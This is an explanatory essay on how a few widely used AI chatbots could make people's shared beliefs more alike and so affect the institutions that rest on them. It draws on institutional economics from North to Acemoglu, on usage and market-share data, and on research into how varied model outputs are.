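# How widespread AI advisors could change the shared beliefs that institutions rest on

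## Institutions, mental models and AI advisors

Institutional economics is the study of how laws, customs and their enforcement shape what people do. One of its main claims is that rules work because people living under them hold roughly similar beliefs about how the world works and what others will do. People take many of those beliefs from advisors they trust, such as lawyers, doctors, newspapers and older relatives. In the past few years, very many people have added AI chatbots to their trusted advisors, and a handful of companies supply most of these chatbots. If enough people take advice from the same few systems, their shared beliefs could change, and so could the institutions that depend on those beliefs.

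Suppose, for example, that a tenant moves out of a flat after four years and the landlord wants to keep a third of the deposit to repaint the walls. Each separately asks a chatbot whether the law allows that and what landlords usually do. If both read that faded paint counts as ordinary wear, that the landlord must pay for the repainting, and that most landlords return the deposit in full, they will probably settle in one email without paying a lawyer. The landlord also loses any advantage from knowing the law better than the tenant.

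The landlord and tenant will share a mistaken belief if the chatbot's answer is wrong for their city, or was right only until the law changed last year. Because they agree, they don't quarrel, and no court or tenants' association learns of the mistake. If this happens across a million tenancies, the custom itself may start to change as landlords do what the chatbot described as usual, eventually making the description accurate.

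### Institutions and the beliefs beneath them

The economic historian Douglass North, in *Institutional Change*, defined an institution as formal rules, informal norms and the means of enforcing both. For the flat, the formal rules are the tenancy statute and the lease. An informal norm might be that decent landlords don't charge for faded paint. Enforcement can come from a person's conscience, retaliation by the other side (a tenant who expects to lose the deposit may withhold the last month's rent), or a third party such as a court.

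North compared institutions to the rules of a game and organizations to its players. An organization is a group of people acting for a common purpose under those rules, such as a firm, a political party, a regulatory agency or a university. A letting agency and a tenants' union are both organizations. The rules determine which skills are rewarded, and organizations acquire those skills. North remarked that organizations will invest in becoming better pirates if piracy brings the highest return.

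A mental model is a person's internal account of how some part of the world works, which they use to predict the results of their actions. The tenant's model of small-claims court includes how long a case takes, whether the judge will care about paint, and whether the landlord will give in at the first letter. AURA Lab's *Mental Models*, a university teaching page, describes such a model as a simplified analog of reality that the mind can run forward, and adds that it "need not be accurate to be useful". North gave these models a large role. In his account, the people who run organizations act on their perceptions of costs and opportunities, whether or not those perceptions are correct.

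A shared mental model is one that many members of a group hold in much the same form. In *Shared Mental Models*, Denzau and North (1993) criticized the standard economic assumption that people know their own interests and choose accordingly. That assumption may work under risk, where the odds are known. Under uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds, people act partly on myths, dogmas, ideologies and half-baked theories. The rest of this section depends on Denzau and North's further claim that an economy's performance depends on its incentives, which are set by its institutions, which in turn depend on the mental models and ideologies that people share.

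Fiori, a scholar of North's work, objects that North treated ideologies only as shared mental models, interpretations of the world that arise from the bottom up. North said little about how formal institutions shape the beliefs of the people under them, and even less about the tools they use to do so. An AI advisor that one company trains and a billion people consult is a plausible tool of that kind.

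### How an AI advisor differs from older sources of advice

An AI advisor is an AI system that people consult for judgments about what is true, normal or wise to do. Whether a system is an advisor depends on how it is used, so a chatbot is one when a tenant asks it about their deposit but not when the tenant asks it to crop a photograph.

People have always had advisors, some with enormous audiences. Five features help distinguish AI advisors from earlier ones: how many people one supplier reaches, whether the exchange is private, whether the advice adapts to the person, whether the person gets a single synthesized answer, and how many independent suppliers there are.

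| Source | Reach of one supplier | Private exchange | Adapts to the person | One synthesized answer | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advisor | Up to a billion or more | Yes | Yes, within the conversation | Usually | Yes |
| Search engine (list of links) | Billions | Yes | A little | No, a ranked list of sources | Yes |
| Broadcaster | Millions | No | No | Often | Usually, within one country |
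| Social media feed | Billions | Partly | Yes, in what it shows | No, many voices | Yes |
| Human professional | Hundreds or thousands | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Like a lawyer or a doctor, an AI advisor gives each person a single answer, in private and adapted to their situation. But it also reaches a large audience from a small number of suppliers, as a search engine or a television network does. No older source combined all these features. A tenant who consults a lawyer gets private, tailored advice from one of many thousands of practitioners, whereas a television programme on housing law gives every viewer the same message, and a tenant watching it cannot describe their own problem.

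Because people consult AI advisors privately, the same advice can reach many of them without becoming common knowledge. A tenant who consults a chatbot doesn't know what the landlord has read, or whether the landlord consulted anything at all. Viewers of a national broadcast, by contrast, know roughly what other viewers saw.

Lawyers also make correlated errors, because those in one country study the same statutes, sit similar examinations and copy one another's standard letters. But under the older arrangement, the tenant could still get a second opinion from someone who had seen other cases and who could lose a licence or a lawsuit for bad advice.

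Search engines are also becoming more like AI advisors. Google now puts an AI-written summary above the links for many searches, and a person who reads only the summary gets one synthesized answer from one company.

### Large models as a social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argued that people should stop picturing large models as intelligent agents in the making. They proposed two other comparisons, which fit the institutional approach well. Like writing, print and internet search, large models give people access to information that others have created. Like markets and bureaucracies, they also reorganize that information, compressing something too complicated for anyone to survey into a form that people can act on.

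The market price is their clearest example. A buyer of copper doesn't need to know about mines, strikes or shipping, because the price condenses all of it into one number. Election results and gross domestic product are similar summaries. Each summary leaves out information, and the omission can do harm. Before the 2008 crisis, central banks watched a few key variables that left out important risks, and paid little attention to housing. A large model is a summary of the same kind, made from text. Farrell and colleagues point out that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants. The tenant with the deposit question is likewise dealing with legislators, advice columnists and people who complained about their landlords on a forum.

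Their article dates from March 2025, and its remarks about what large models cannot do have become outdated faster than the comparison. The comparison still holds because it concerns the position these systems occupy between people, and a much more capable model consulted by a billion people would still be an intermediary between them and everything it condensed.

Any such summary leaves something out, and some people may gain from the omission. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. The market grew, and honest traders benefited. But the owners of the grain elevators could mix just enough good wheat into poor wheat to lift the mixture into a higher-priced grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold them the good wheat. The farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the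 grading rules looked like a technical matter.

An answer about "what landlords usually do" is a grade in this sense, and it fits the common case. Statistical models trained for good average performance do worst on rare cases, often without any sign that the case is rare, so the errors will affect the lodger, the tenant of a converted boat, or the family in the one city with an unusual ordinance. Once people rely on the summary, interested parties also have a reason to influence its sources. A landlords' association could publish hundreds of web pages about "standard" deductions and hope that the next model learns from them.

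Farrell and colleagues left open whether all this makes a society more uniform. They contrasted Max Weber's fear that markets and bureaucracies would make life more uniform with John Stuart Mill's hope that trade would acquaint people with other ways of living. They thought large models fit Weber's fear better because of that pull toward the common case. Yet the same models hold a great range of human perspectives, and designers could draw on that range by having several models debate one another. The researchers were less even-handed about power, warning that central ownership may let the owners of the models keep the gains from efficiency at other people's expense. Print and markets went through something like this, and people had to fight for the safeguards that societies eventually put around them, including libel law, peer review, deposit insurance and securities regulators.

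### How many people ask, and whom they ask

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November 2026, about 200 million more than two months earlier, according to Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product at OpenAI. His figure appears in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a digest of an article in the newsletter Big Technology. Fry also said that ChatGPT gets about a fifth as many queries of the kind people once typed into a search engine as Google does. 林 (2026) reported in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, a Taiwanese news story, that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, and that AI Mode, a separate feature of Google's search engine, has also passed a billion. Monthly counts run high because they include anyone who opened the app even once.

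Gallup asked young people whether they use AI for advice, which counts of AI users don't show because they also include people who only want a recipe or a line of code. The online survey covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost 40% of young Brazilians use AI every day, compared with 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain, where nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month.

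For adults, the most detailed breakdown by subject is Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. It found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (under a slightly different question), and that 24% use them daily. Among all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice (about two in five chatbot users), 20% for diet and fitness, 13% for news and 10% for emotional support or advice. Pew's list of uses leaves out law, rent and money, so the survey doesn't show how many tenants ask chatbots about their deposits.

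The half of the country that doesn't use chatbots matters just as much to a theory about shared beliefs. Roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use one, and when Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) at Pew asked non-users, about seven in ten said they were unlikely to start in the next 12 months. Any effect on beliefs will therefore appear first among the young. But AI can still influence non-users indirectly. Their lawyer or nephew may consult a chatbot for them, and 60% of US adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which is more than use chatbots.

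How concentrated the supply is depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic to generative AI websites (Similarweb) | October 2026 | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| Market share of AI assistant apps (Sensor Tower) | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Web and app sessions across six chatbots (Graphite) | September 2026 | Over 81% | – | – |
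| US adults who ever use it (Pew) | February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% |

林 collected the website and app figures. The 81% is from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), which put ChatGPT at about 61 billion of 76 billion sessions in one month. One person can use several chatbots, so Pew's percentages are not market shares. The website count misses Gemini's use on Android phones and inside Google's search engine, so it probably understates Google's share.

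The AI market has moved from one dominant supplier to three large ones, but it still has few suppliers. The top three took 91% of web traffic in October and 84% of the app market in May. ChatGPT did lose its majority by the app measure, and in June Hale (2026) treated the drop as the end of a honeymoon (*ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). Claude's share of web traffic rose from 2.3% to 11.5% in a year. Still, the difference between one supplier and three is slight compared with the number of lawyers, doctors and clergy in even a small country. It would matter a great deal if the three gave different advice, but market shares don't show whether they do.

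### The worry, step by step

Put together, these pieces make an argument that AI advice could damage institutions:

1. Institutions rest on beliefs that people share.
2. Advice that people trust shapes those beliefs.
3. A few AI advisors give very large numbers of people similar advice.
4. That advice moves what people believe, and makes their beliefs more alike.
5. When beliefs vary less, institutions become worse at finding and correcting their errors.
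6. Whoever shapes the advice gains bargaining power, meaning the ability to obtain a larger share of a joint gain or a rule closer to what they want.

Each step can fail separately. Tenancy law might depend mostly on courts and bailiffs and little on what tenants and landlords believe, though the expectation that the bailiff will come is itself a belief. People might ask for advice and then do what they had already planned. Rival chatbots might disagree, or one chatbot might answer the landlord and the tenant differently because they worded the question differently. Advice can also change many people's beliefs without making them more alike, if it pushes each person further in the direction they already leaned.

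The claim about error correction is also weaker when beliefs converge on the truth. If tenants and landlords across a country all learn the actual rule about paint, their beliefs become less varied, but they are better off. The loss of variety does harm only later, if the rule changes or turns out to be bad and fewer people hold the unusual opinion that would have led someone to notice.

The argument about bargaining power can fail for different reasons. The companies may be unable to steer their models precisely, or they may lose business to competitors if they try. Equal advice for both sides can also narrow a gap in power, as it did for the tenant who would otherwise have had to rely on the landlord's account of the law.

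These two conclusions rest on different assumptions. Institutions lose their ability to correct themselves only if advice is similar across suppliers, people follow it, and the resulting uniformity reaches those who would otherwise have objected. A company needs much less to tilt a bargain. If one popular chatbot's advice slightly favored landlords, it would affect that chatbot's users even if every rival's advice favored tenants.

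## How shared beliefs hold institutions in place

The economist Douglass North argued that people make rules according to their beliefs and then judge the results by those same beliefs, so a society can keep rules based on a mistake for generations. His critics reply that he gave too much weight to beliefs and too little to interests and force. If they are right, many rules might stay the same even if AI advice changed what everyone believed.

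### From uncertainty to rules and back

North (2005), in *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time*, began with uncertainty and argued that it persists mainly because people keep changing the world they are trying to predict. For example, a landlord who has mastered the deposit rules may then face a new statute, or tenants who have learned to photograph the walls on the day they move in.

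*Learning, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (Mantzavinos, North and Shariq, 2004) describes how people learn by testing mental models against experience. If a model predicts correctly, the person keeps it. If it fails, they try an analogy with something familiar, and they invent a new model only if that fails too. A model that events repeatedly confirm becomes a belief. The person grows emotionally attached to it, and it filters what they learn next. Mental models become shared when people who face the same problems talk to one another and form similar ones. North listed four sources for these models: genetic inheritance, culture, the everyday problems a person has to solve, and learning from outside their local environment. AI advisors have made this last kind of learning much easier.

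In North's account, the beliefs that dominate rule-making are those of political and economic entrepreneurs "in a position to make policies", such as legislators and the heads of large organizations. What a few hundred ministers' aides ask a chatbot may therefore affect formal rules more than what a million tenants ask it. The tenants' questions matter for informal norms, because those norms grow out of the way ordinary people deal with one another.

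North followed the sequence among American farmers of the late nineteenth century. Farmers could see that a railroad or grain elevator charged some customers more than others, but it was harder to see why farming paid badly. The Populist Party blamed the gold standard, monopolies and bankers in its platform. Whether or not that diagnosis was right, it changed the country's political and economic rules. Judges also acted on their own models. In *Munn v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court let states regulate what grain elevators charged, a decision that historians treat as a milestone in the growth of regulation. North thought that whether the justices understood where the decision would lead depended on how accurately they had learned the effects of existing laws.

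New rules have many unintended results. A legislature can change only the formal rules, but the outcome also depends on norms and enforcement, so even lawmakers with a correct model can get a result they didn't want. People notice some of what happens, revise their models and press for further changes. Mantzavinos and colleagues drew this as a chain from reality to beliefs, institutions, policies, outcomes and then an altered reality, which people again know only through their beliefs.

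### Why wrong beliefs last

North reasoned that people who want the same things can go on disagreeing because they see only some of the consequences of their choices. If they saw all of them, they would gradually correct their models and come to agree. He quoted the economist Frank Hahn's remark that people can hold and act on a continuum of theories "without ever encountering events which lead them to change their theories". Two societies whose members want the same things can therefore settle on different rules, and each society's experience will seem to confirm its own.

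People who act on a belief often prevent evidence against it from appearing, which makes the belief self-confirming. A tenant who thinks that courts always side with landlords accepts a deduction from the deposit and so never learns what a court would have decided. On a larger scale, the American colonists believed that British policy after 1763 would destroy their economy. Douglass North thought they were wrong, since Canada did very well inside the empire, but once the colonies had left, nobody could observe how their economy would have done if they had stayed.

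A chatbot can't supply evidence that nobody has produced. If few tenants sue over paint, the chatbot has few judgments to learn from and perhaps many forum posts about how pointless it is to sue. It may then discourage the next tenant from suing, so another case never reaches a judge.

### Why rules usually change slowly

Path dependence means that the choices open to a society now depend on the ones it made earlier. Mantzavinos and colleagues traced it first to the mind. People interpret new events using the mental models they already have, so a model that has worked for a long time becomes hard to revise. Institutions become rigid too, because once everyone has learned one solution to a problem, they apply it without thinking whenever a similar problem comes up. Stable rules then make the economy path dependent as well, because they keep steering effort and invention in the same direction.

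North added that institutions also persist because organizations have an interest in keeping them. For example, a letting agency that has trained its staff, drafted its contracts and set its fees under the present deposit rules has a reason to defend those rules. Each rule change also creates losers, so changing many rules at once provokes more opposition than changing a few.

His main example was American land policy. The Northwest Ordinance of 1787 let settlers own land outright and set out how new territories could become states. Over the following decades, Congress gave squatters first claim on their plots, cut the minimum size of a sale and finally gave land away, all within the framework of the 1780s. Some results were probably unforeseen. The Ordinance's ban on slavery in the territory attracted many settlers from New England, who were more literate than other settlers and helped bring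 about early spending on public schools.

Change can also happen quickly. North attributed revolutions to gridlock, in which the opposing sides have no body that can broker a compromise and leaders who offer one lose their followers. Even then, he thought, the result is less revolutionary than the rhetoric, because a new government can replace the formal rules overnight but not the norms. Denzau and North compared shifts in ideology to scientific revolutions, in which inconsistencies build up for years before people quickly reorganize their ideas. Ferguson's *Facing Uncertainty* (2019) added that imitation can turn a few conversions into a cascade.

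Acemoglu and Robinson (2025) argue in *Culture, Institutions, and Social Equilibria* that economists' choice of mathematics has made change look slower than it is. In the usual models, the share of people who hold some value, *x*, changes at a rate d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *z*), where *z* is an outside condition. A war or a new technology may make *z* jump, but this changes only the speed at which *x* moves, so *x* still has to pass through every level between the old one and the new one.

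Their alternative distinguishes a culture's stock of ideas, which changes slowly, from the connections people make among them, which can change within a few years. In seventeenth-century England, supporters of the Stuart kings used the Bible and old English custom to defend the divine right of kings. Their opponents used the same Bible and much the same customs to argue that authority came from the people, and this view took hold quickly in parts of the population. More recently, American opinion on gay marriage changed within a decade.

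These examples show that shared beliefs can shift fast, but not how often they do, because Acemoglu and Robinson picked cases in which a shift took place. Speed matters for AI advice because about half of American adults took up chatbots within a few years. Any effect on norms is decades away if they change only as one generation replaces another, but it could come much sooner if people can quickly recombine ideas they already hold.

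### Cognitive rules and the experts behind them

The economic historians Avner Greif and Joel Mokyr admired North but thought he had put too much weight on individual learning. They started instead from society, treating cognitive rules as socially accepted beliefs that people take as given when they make choices, much as drivers do with the rules of the road. A person can follow or ignore such a rule but normally can't set it. For example, most people who believe that smoking causes cancer have never looked at the studies and believe it because it is the accepted view.

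To last, a cognitive rule has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each person finds it worthwhile to follow given how others act. It also has to be self-confirming, meaning that what people observe when they follow it doesn't refute it. But it doesn't have to be correct. For centuries, doctors bled patients who had a fever. They credited the bleeding when a patient recovered, and assumed that those who died had died in spite of it. No patient or family could have discovered the mistake, because that would have required bleeding a large group of patients chosen at random, leaving another group alone and comparing how many survived.

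Greif and Mokyr found no historical evidence that good cognitive rules reliably drive out bad ones. Girolamo Fracastoro proposed a germ theory of disease in 1546, about fifty years before the first microscope, but scientists could not demonstrate it until they had the better microscopes of the nineteenth century. In the meantime, false theories that nobody could disprove lasted longer than his, which was mostly correct.

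Events can refute some political beliefs more easily than others. A Chinese emperor claimed a mandate from Heaven, whose signs were peace and prosperity, so a run of famines and invasions counted as evidence that he had lost it. European kings who claimed a divine right demanded obedience however well or badly they ruled, which made their claim much harder to test.

The most important cognitive rules may be the meta-rules, which determine which beliefs, evidence and experts count as valid. A false belief with an ancient source is fairly safe where people settle questions by consulting ancient texts. It is less safe where they rely on experiments, although they still have to agree on what to accept when nobody can run the experiment. "If the chatbot says so, it is probably right" is also a meta-rule, and someone who adopts it will take on thousands of particular beliefs without weighing each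 one.

No individual can check more than a small part of what they need to know, so every society relies on experts. Greif and Mokyr asked how experts form their beliefs, who appoints them, who chooses the appointers, and what people do when experts disagree. The same questions apply to AI advisors.

Developers first train an AI advisor's model to predict an enormous body of writing, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. The model learns society's existing cognitive rules from this writing, including mistaken ones that no single reader could have caught. The ratings add meta-rules the developer chooses, such as whether one court judgment should outweigh a hundred forum posts. Training on so much writing can also help the user, because the writing includes controlled trials. A fever patient who asks a chatbot about bloodletting today draws on comparisons that no patient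 in 1700 could have made.

Medical schools and government-backed licensing boards choose who becomes a doctor. A general-purpose chatbot usually needs no such licence. A company releases it, phone makers and employers choose which one to preinstall, and users pick from those available. Users are poorly placed to judge, because they are asking about things they don't know.

Consulting an authority can also strengthen it. In 751 the pope, who needed soldiers, approved Pepin the Short as king of the Franks. Greif and Mokyr observe that being asked to legitimize a ruler was itself a source of power. A judge who openly relies on a chatbot may similarly add to the authority of the chatbot and its owner.

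Disagreement is harder to see when people get advice from a chatbot. A patient who gets conflicting opinions from two doctors knows that the question is open and can ask a third. A chatbot that combines different views into one answer may leave out the dispute, and then the user can't choose a side. Developers can train models to set out the main positions instead, and users can ask for them. But someone who gets different answers from two chatbots still needs a rule for choosing between them.

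### Institutions as equilibria

North included enforcement in his definition of an institution, but police officers and judges also need a reason to enforce the rules. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, recommended treating institutions as equilibria, in which each person does best by carrying on as they are, given what they expect everyone else to do. Traffic law helps Americans coordinate, but they drive on the right because they expect other drivers to do so and don't want to crash.

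The difference shows up when people expect behavior that the law forbids. In Greif and Kingston's example, the speed limit on Massachusetts highways is 65 miles an hour, but police sometimes stop drivers doing 85 and never those doing 68. Most drivers behave accordingly. Similarly, countries that suffer from corruption generally have laws against it, but they also have a settled pattern in which officials take bribes and other people go along.

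*The republic of beliefs* (Basu, 2015) proposes a new approach to law and economics, partly to explain why laws in developing countries so often look good on paper but go unenforced. On this account, a new law works if it changes what people expect of one another, including the police, since it doesn't change what they are physically able to do. *Republic of Beliefs* (Dasgupta and Radoniqi, 2021) tested the idea in an experiment on corruption that manipulated participants' beliefs about the legal environment. Introducing an anti-corruption law was not enough by itself to bring about the better equilibrium. Masahiko Aoki's *Institutions as cognitive media between strategic interactions and individual beliefs* argues that people act on their beliefs about the game, and that institutions are the social artifacts that connect those beliefs to how others actually play.

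All three approaches depend on second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe or will do. These beliefs differ from beliefs about the world, such as the belief that bleeding cures fever. A small calculation shows why the difference matters.

Suppose officials in a town demand bribes, and each resident decides whether to report them. Reporting is worth more when others do it too, because the authorities can ignore one complaint but not a thousand. Let *s* be the share of other residents who report. The net benefit of reporting is 10*s* − 4, where the 4 stands for the time it takes and the risk of revenge. The net benefit of staying silent is 0.

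| Share of others expected to report | Payoff from reporting | Payoff from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4 | 0 |
| 20% | −2 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | 0 |
| 100% | 6 | 0 |

Reporting is at least as good for a resident as silence when 10*s* − 4 ≥ 0, which means the resident expects at least 40% of the others to report. If all residents expect the others to report, they all report, and each gains 6. If they all expect silence, nobody reports, because anyone who did would lose 4. Both patterns sustain themselves, but the balance at exactly 40%, where residents are indifferent, is fragile. A slight rise in expectations would lead everyone to report, and a slight fall would lead everyone to stay silent.

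The silent town is worse off than the reporting town, yet its residents need not be mistaken about anything, since they correctly expect silence. Making reporting easier would not necessarily lead them to act. Reducing the burden of reporting from 4 to 2 lowers the threshold from 40% to 20%, but a resident who expects nobody else to report still loses by reporting. An accurate chatbot could tell each resident the law, the procedure and the true burden of reporting, and add correctly that hardly anyone reports, without changing what any of them does.

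Suppose instead that the authorities have quietly introduced witness protection and a reward, so that someone who reports alone now gains 1 rather than losing 4. The residents still believe they would lose 4, so nobody reports and nobody discovers the change. An outside observer would see the same silence in both towns, but in this one it rests on a false belief about the world, of the kind Hahn had in mind, and the same accurate chatbot could quickly end it.

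Some beliefs also help make themselves true. Greif and Kingston describe a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which people differ over whether effort or luck decides who gets rich. In a country where most people believe in effort, they vote for low taxes and little redistribution, so effort pays well and parents have good reason to teach their children that it does. In a country where most people believe in luck, they vote for more redistribution, so effort earns less and the belief in luck also seems justified. An AI advisor trained on one country's experience could give a well-supported account of how people get rich that would mislead users in the other.

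Treating institutions as equilibria makes change harder to explain, because in an equilibrium nobody has a reason to act differently. Greif and Laitin (2004) therefore studied how institutions change from within as well as through outside shocks. At the trade fairs of medieval Champagne, for example, merchants could trust strangers because if one merchant cheated, the victim's side held his whole home community responsible, and that community then punished him. Trade grew under this system, and that growth created pressure for governments to replace the system with courts that could punish individual merchants directly.

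### Interests and force

Economists who emphasize power offer a simpler explanation of bad rules. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, argued that whoever holds political power tends to choose the rules that benefit that group most, even if those rules make the country poorer. They call this the social conflict view. On this view, unlike in North's account, a country can keep ruinous rules even when everyone knows they are ruinous. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave the three men the economics prize, it credited this line of work with explaining why growth-promoting institutions do or don't take hold.

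Good rules enlarge the economy, so in principle the winners could pay the rulers to accept them. Acemoglu and his colleagues think such deals fail because nobody can enforce them. A dictator may promise not to seize a factory once someone has built it, but no court can make him keep his word. If he steps down in return for a pension, the new government can stop paying it. In 1986 the Reagan administration tried to persuade Jean-Claude Duvalier, the dictator of Haiti, to go into exile. He agreed, and the White House announced his departure. The next day he changed his mind, unsure whether anyone would protect him.

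Rulers may also block growth because it would strengthen their opponents. Russia built hardly any railways under Tsar Nicholas I (1825–1855). Historians cited by Acemoglu and his colleagues say the government feared that industry would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would carry them around. Nicholas's successor began a large railway-building program after Russia lost the Crimean War, and the political tensions that followed were consistent with those fears. More accurate advice on the subject would not have changed Nicholas's mind, because he seems to have understood railways well enough.

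Defenders of the beliefs view can answer that force also depends on expectations. A tsar relies on soldiers to make arrests, and they obey partly because each expects the others to obey and to punish him if he doesn't. Greif and Kingston describe Barry Weingast's account of seventeenth-century England, in which the king could abuse one political faction as long as the other stood by. After the two factions combined to remove James II, they wrote down the limits they would unite to enforce against any future king. The new constitution worked because each side knew from it when it could count on the other. Even Duvalier's case depended on a second-order belief, his doubt about what his protectors would do, although that doubt may have been entirely reasonable.

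That reply shows that beliefs matter, but not that mistaken beliefs do. When people understand their situation correctly but can't make credible promises, better information won't free them. They need a way to hold one another to their promises, such as a constitution they expect others to defend.

Greif and Mokyr argued that ideas and interests evolve together, each changing the conditions under which the other develops. In 1302 Philip the Fair of France was in conflict with the pope and needed another source of legitimacy, so he summoned the Estates General, an assembly of his subjects, for support. Other European monarchs also promoted the idea that a king rules by consent, because it helped them against the pope. Later monarchs found the assemblies inconvenient and turned to divine right to weaken them, but the claim to representation returned in the nineteenth century. Self-interest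 explains why kings took up the idea of consent, but not why their subjects kept using it against them. Greif and Mokyr also pointed out that some beliefs have little to do with profit. It is hard to identify anyone whose income depended on Newton's mechanics of the planets, for example.

The two camps have moved closer together. Acemoglu and Robinson now treat culture, institutions and political power as parts of one equilibrium, in which rival groups compete to persuade the population of their own interpretations. McCloskey, in *Max U vs. Humanomics*, argues that economists still give ideas too little credit. On her account, England's ethics changed before its great enrichment, while its laws and procedures changed little.

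This dispute suggests that the effect of AI advice on a rule depends on what keeps the rule in place. Advice can change the most where people misjudge the world or one another, as they may with deposits or bribes, and the least where a powerful group knows what it wants and others know they can't stop it. Many rules rest on both power and belief. For example, a landlords' association may lobby for a deposit rule out of self-interest, and the rule may survive because most tenants think it is fair.

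### Beliefs imposed from above

North's account of beliefs is bottom-up, and *Ideologies and beliefs in Douglass North's theory* (Ambrosino and Fiori, 2018) adds the tools that governments can use to shape beliefs. Governments can use schools, sponsored associations and propaganda to bring popular beliefs into line with official rules. Mokyr makes a similar point about compulsory schooling, which states introduced partly to give children the beliefs and values that people in power thought they should have.

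Shared beliefs can affect even small matters, such as whether people wear helmets. Before the 1960s, the Soviet government ran a campaign to denigrate people who wore helmets, because the helmets came from the West. When Soviet factories began making them, the propaganda changed, and so did the social meaning of wearing one. The government had changed a second-order belief, which is what people thought others would think of someone in a helmet, although nobody had learned anything new about head injuries.

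North gave a partial answer. He attributed dominant beliefs to policymakers, which gives the top of society a special place, and in his later work on the Soviet Union he described leaders who turned the theories of Marx, Engels and Lenin into institutions. Ambrosino and Fiori accept this but still find no account of how official theory reached ordinary people. Storr (2008), in *North's Underdeveloped Ideological Entrepreneur*, found a similar gap, because North leaves unclear whether the people who promote new ideologies create ideas, spot openings for them or merely react to changing prices.

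The gap makes North's theory harder to apply to AI advisors, because a chatbot can carry beliefs in both directions. It condenses what millions of people have written, which is bottom-up, and a company then decides how it should answer, which is top-down. Users also bring it their own questions, which they seldom do with propaganda. North's theory does little to predict which direction will dominate.

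History suggests a limit on what those at the top can do. The Bolsheviks suppressed the traditional celebration of Christmas and New Year, met widespread resentment, and then brought back Grandfather Frost and the Snow Maiden under state sponsorship. Ambrosino and Fiori conclude that new beliefs succeed when their promoters build them out of existing ones. In *Institutional Change and the Importance of Understanding Shared Mental Models*, Shughart, Thomas and Thomas (2020) draw a related lesson, that economists should pay more attention to people acting as entrepreneurs within their own shared models and less to the economist as an expert who prescribes policy from outside.

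Control from above can also keep rulers from learning about their mistakes. North blamed the Soviet collapse partly on a lack of adaptive efficiency, his term for a society's ability to try alternatives and discard failures. Soviet citizens and organizations had few ways to respond to bad rules or demand better ones, so the leadership kept applying its theory long after people could have told it what was going wrong.

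## Whether different AI advisors give the same advice

Three companies supply most of the chatbots people use, but that would matter less if their chatbots gave different advice. If a thousand tenants ask one chatbot about faded paint, they may all get much the same answer. If models from different companies also give similar answers, a tenant using ChatGPT and a landlord using Gemini get similar advice. And if those models make the same mistakes, a tenant who checks one chatbot against the other gets the same wrong answer from both.

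Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. One model might give the same answer word for word every time, while another model consistently gives a different one. Two models might write in the same style and still get different legal questions wrong.

A monoculture exists when many people or organizations make decisions with the same model. Errors are correlated when several advisors make them together, so that they do not cancel out. A market with three suppliers can behave much like a monoculture if their models' errors are correlated enough.

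| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| One model repeats itself | The range of distinct claims in many answers from one model | The range in web pages or human answers on the same topic |
| Different models resemble one another | How similar their answers to one request are | How similar different people's answers to that request are |
| Different models make the same mistakes | How often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong | How often chance, or two people, would produce the same match |

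Researchers disagree mostly about the comparison. A similarity score means little until one knows how similar the answers would have been anyway.

### The range of one model's answers

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured repetition on a large scale, across 27 systems from four families: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT. It did not test Claude or Gemini.

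The researchers took 155 topics, such as democracy, nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, and put each into the same 200 requests ("write me an essay about…"). This produced 1.7 million responses, which another language model split into about 70 million claims. A further program then grouped two claims together if each implied the other. For example, "The landlord has two weeks to return the deposit" and "Deposits are due back within 14 days" would count as one claim.

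To score the result, the team borrowed a measure that ecologists use for counting species, called Hill–Shannon diversity:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that fall in group *i*. If a system makes four claims equally often, *D* is 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of its output and the other three 10% each, *D* drops to about 2.6. It takes more answers to find all the claims of a system that makes many rare ones, so the researchers also trimmed the samples until each covered about the same proportion of what its system could produce.

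They compared the systems with the top 40 Google results for each topic. The web pages scored 3,110 on average, and GPT-5, the most varied system, scored 2,621. Web search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which means GPT-5 was about 16% less varied than web search. (University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release, incorrectly gave the second figure as 18.7%.) The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages captured a smaller share of what the web contains than the other samples did of what their systems can produce.

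The range of claims widened over three years in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in GPT-5 and Gemma 3, but most systems had a much narrower range than GPT-5. A typical model answering from memory scored an estimated 940, less than a third of the score for web search. Giving it retrieved web pages added about 660. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more of their training text.

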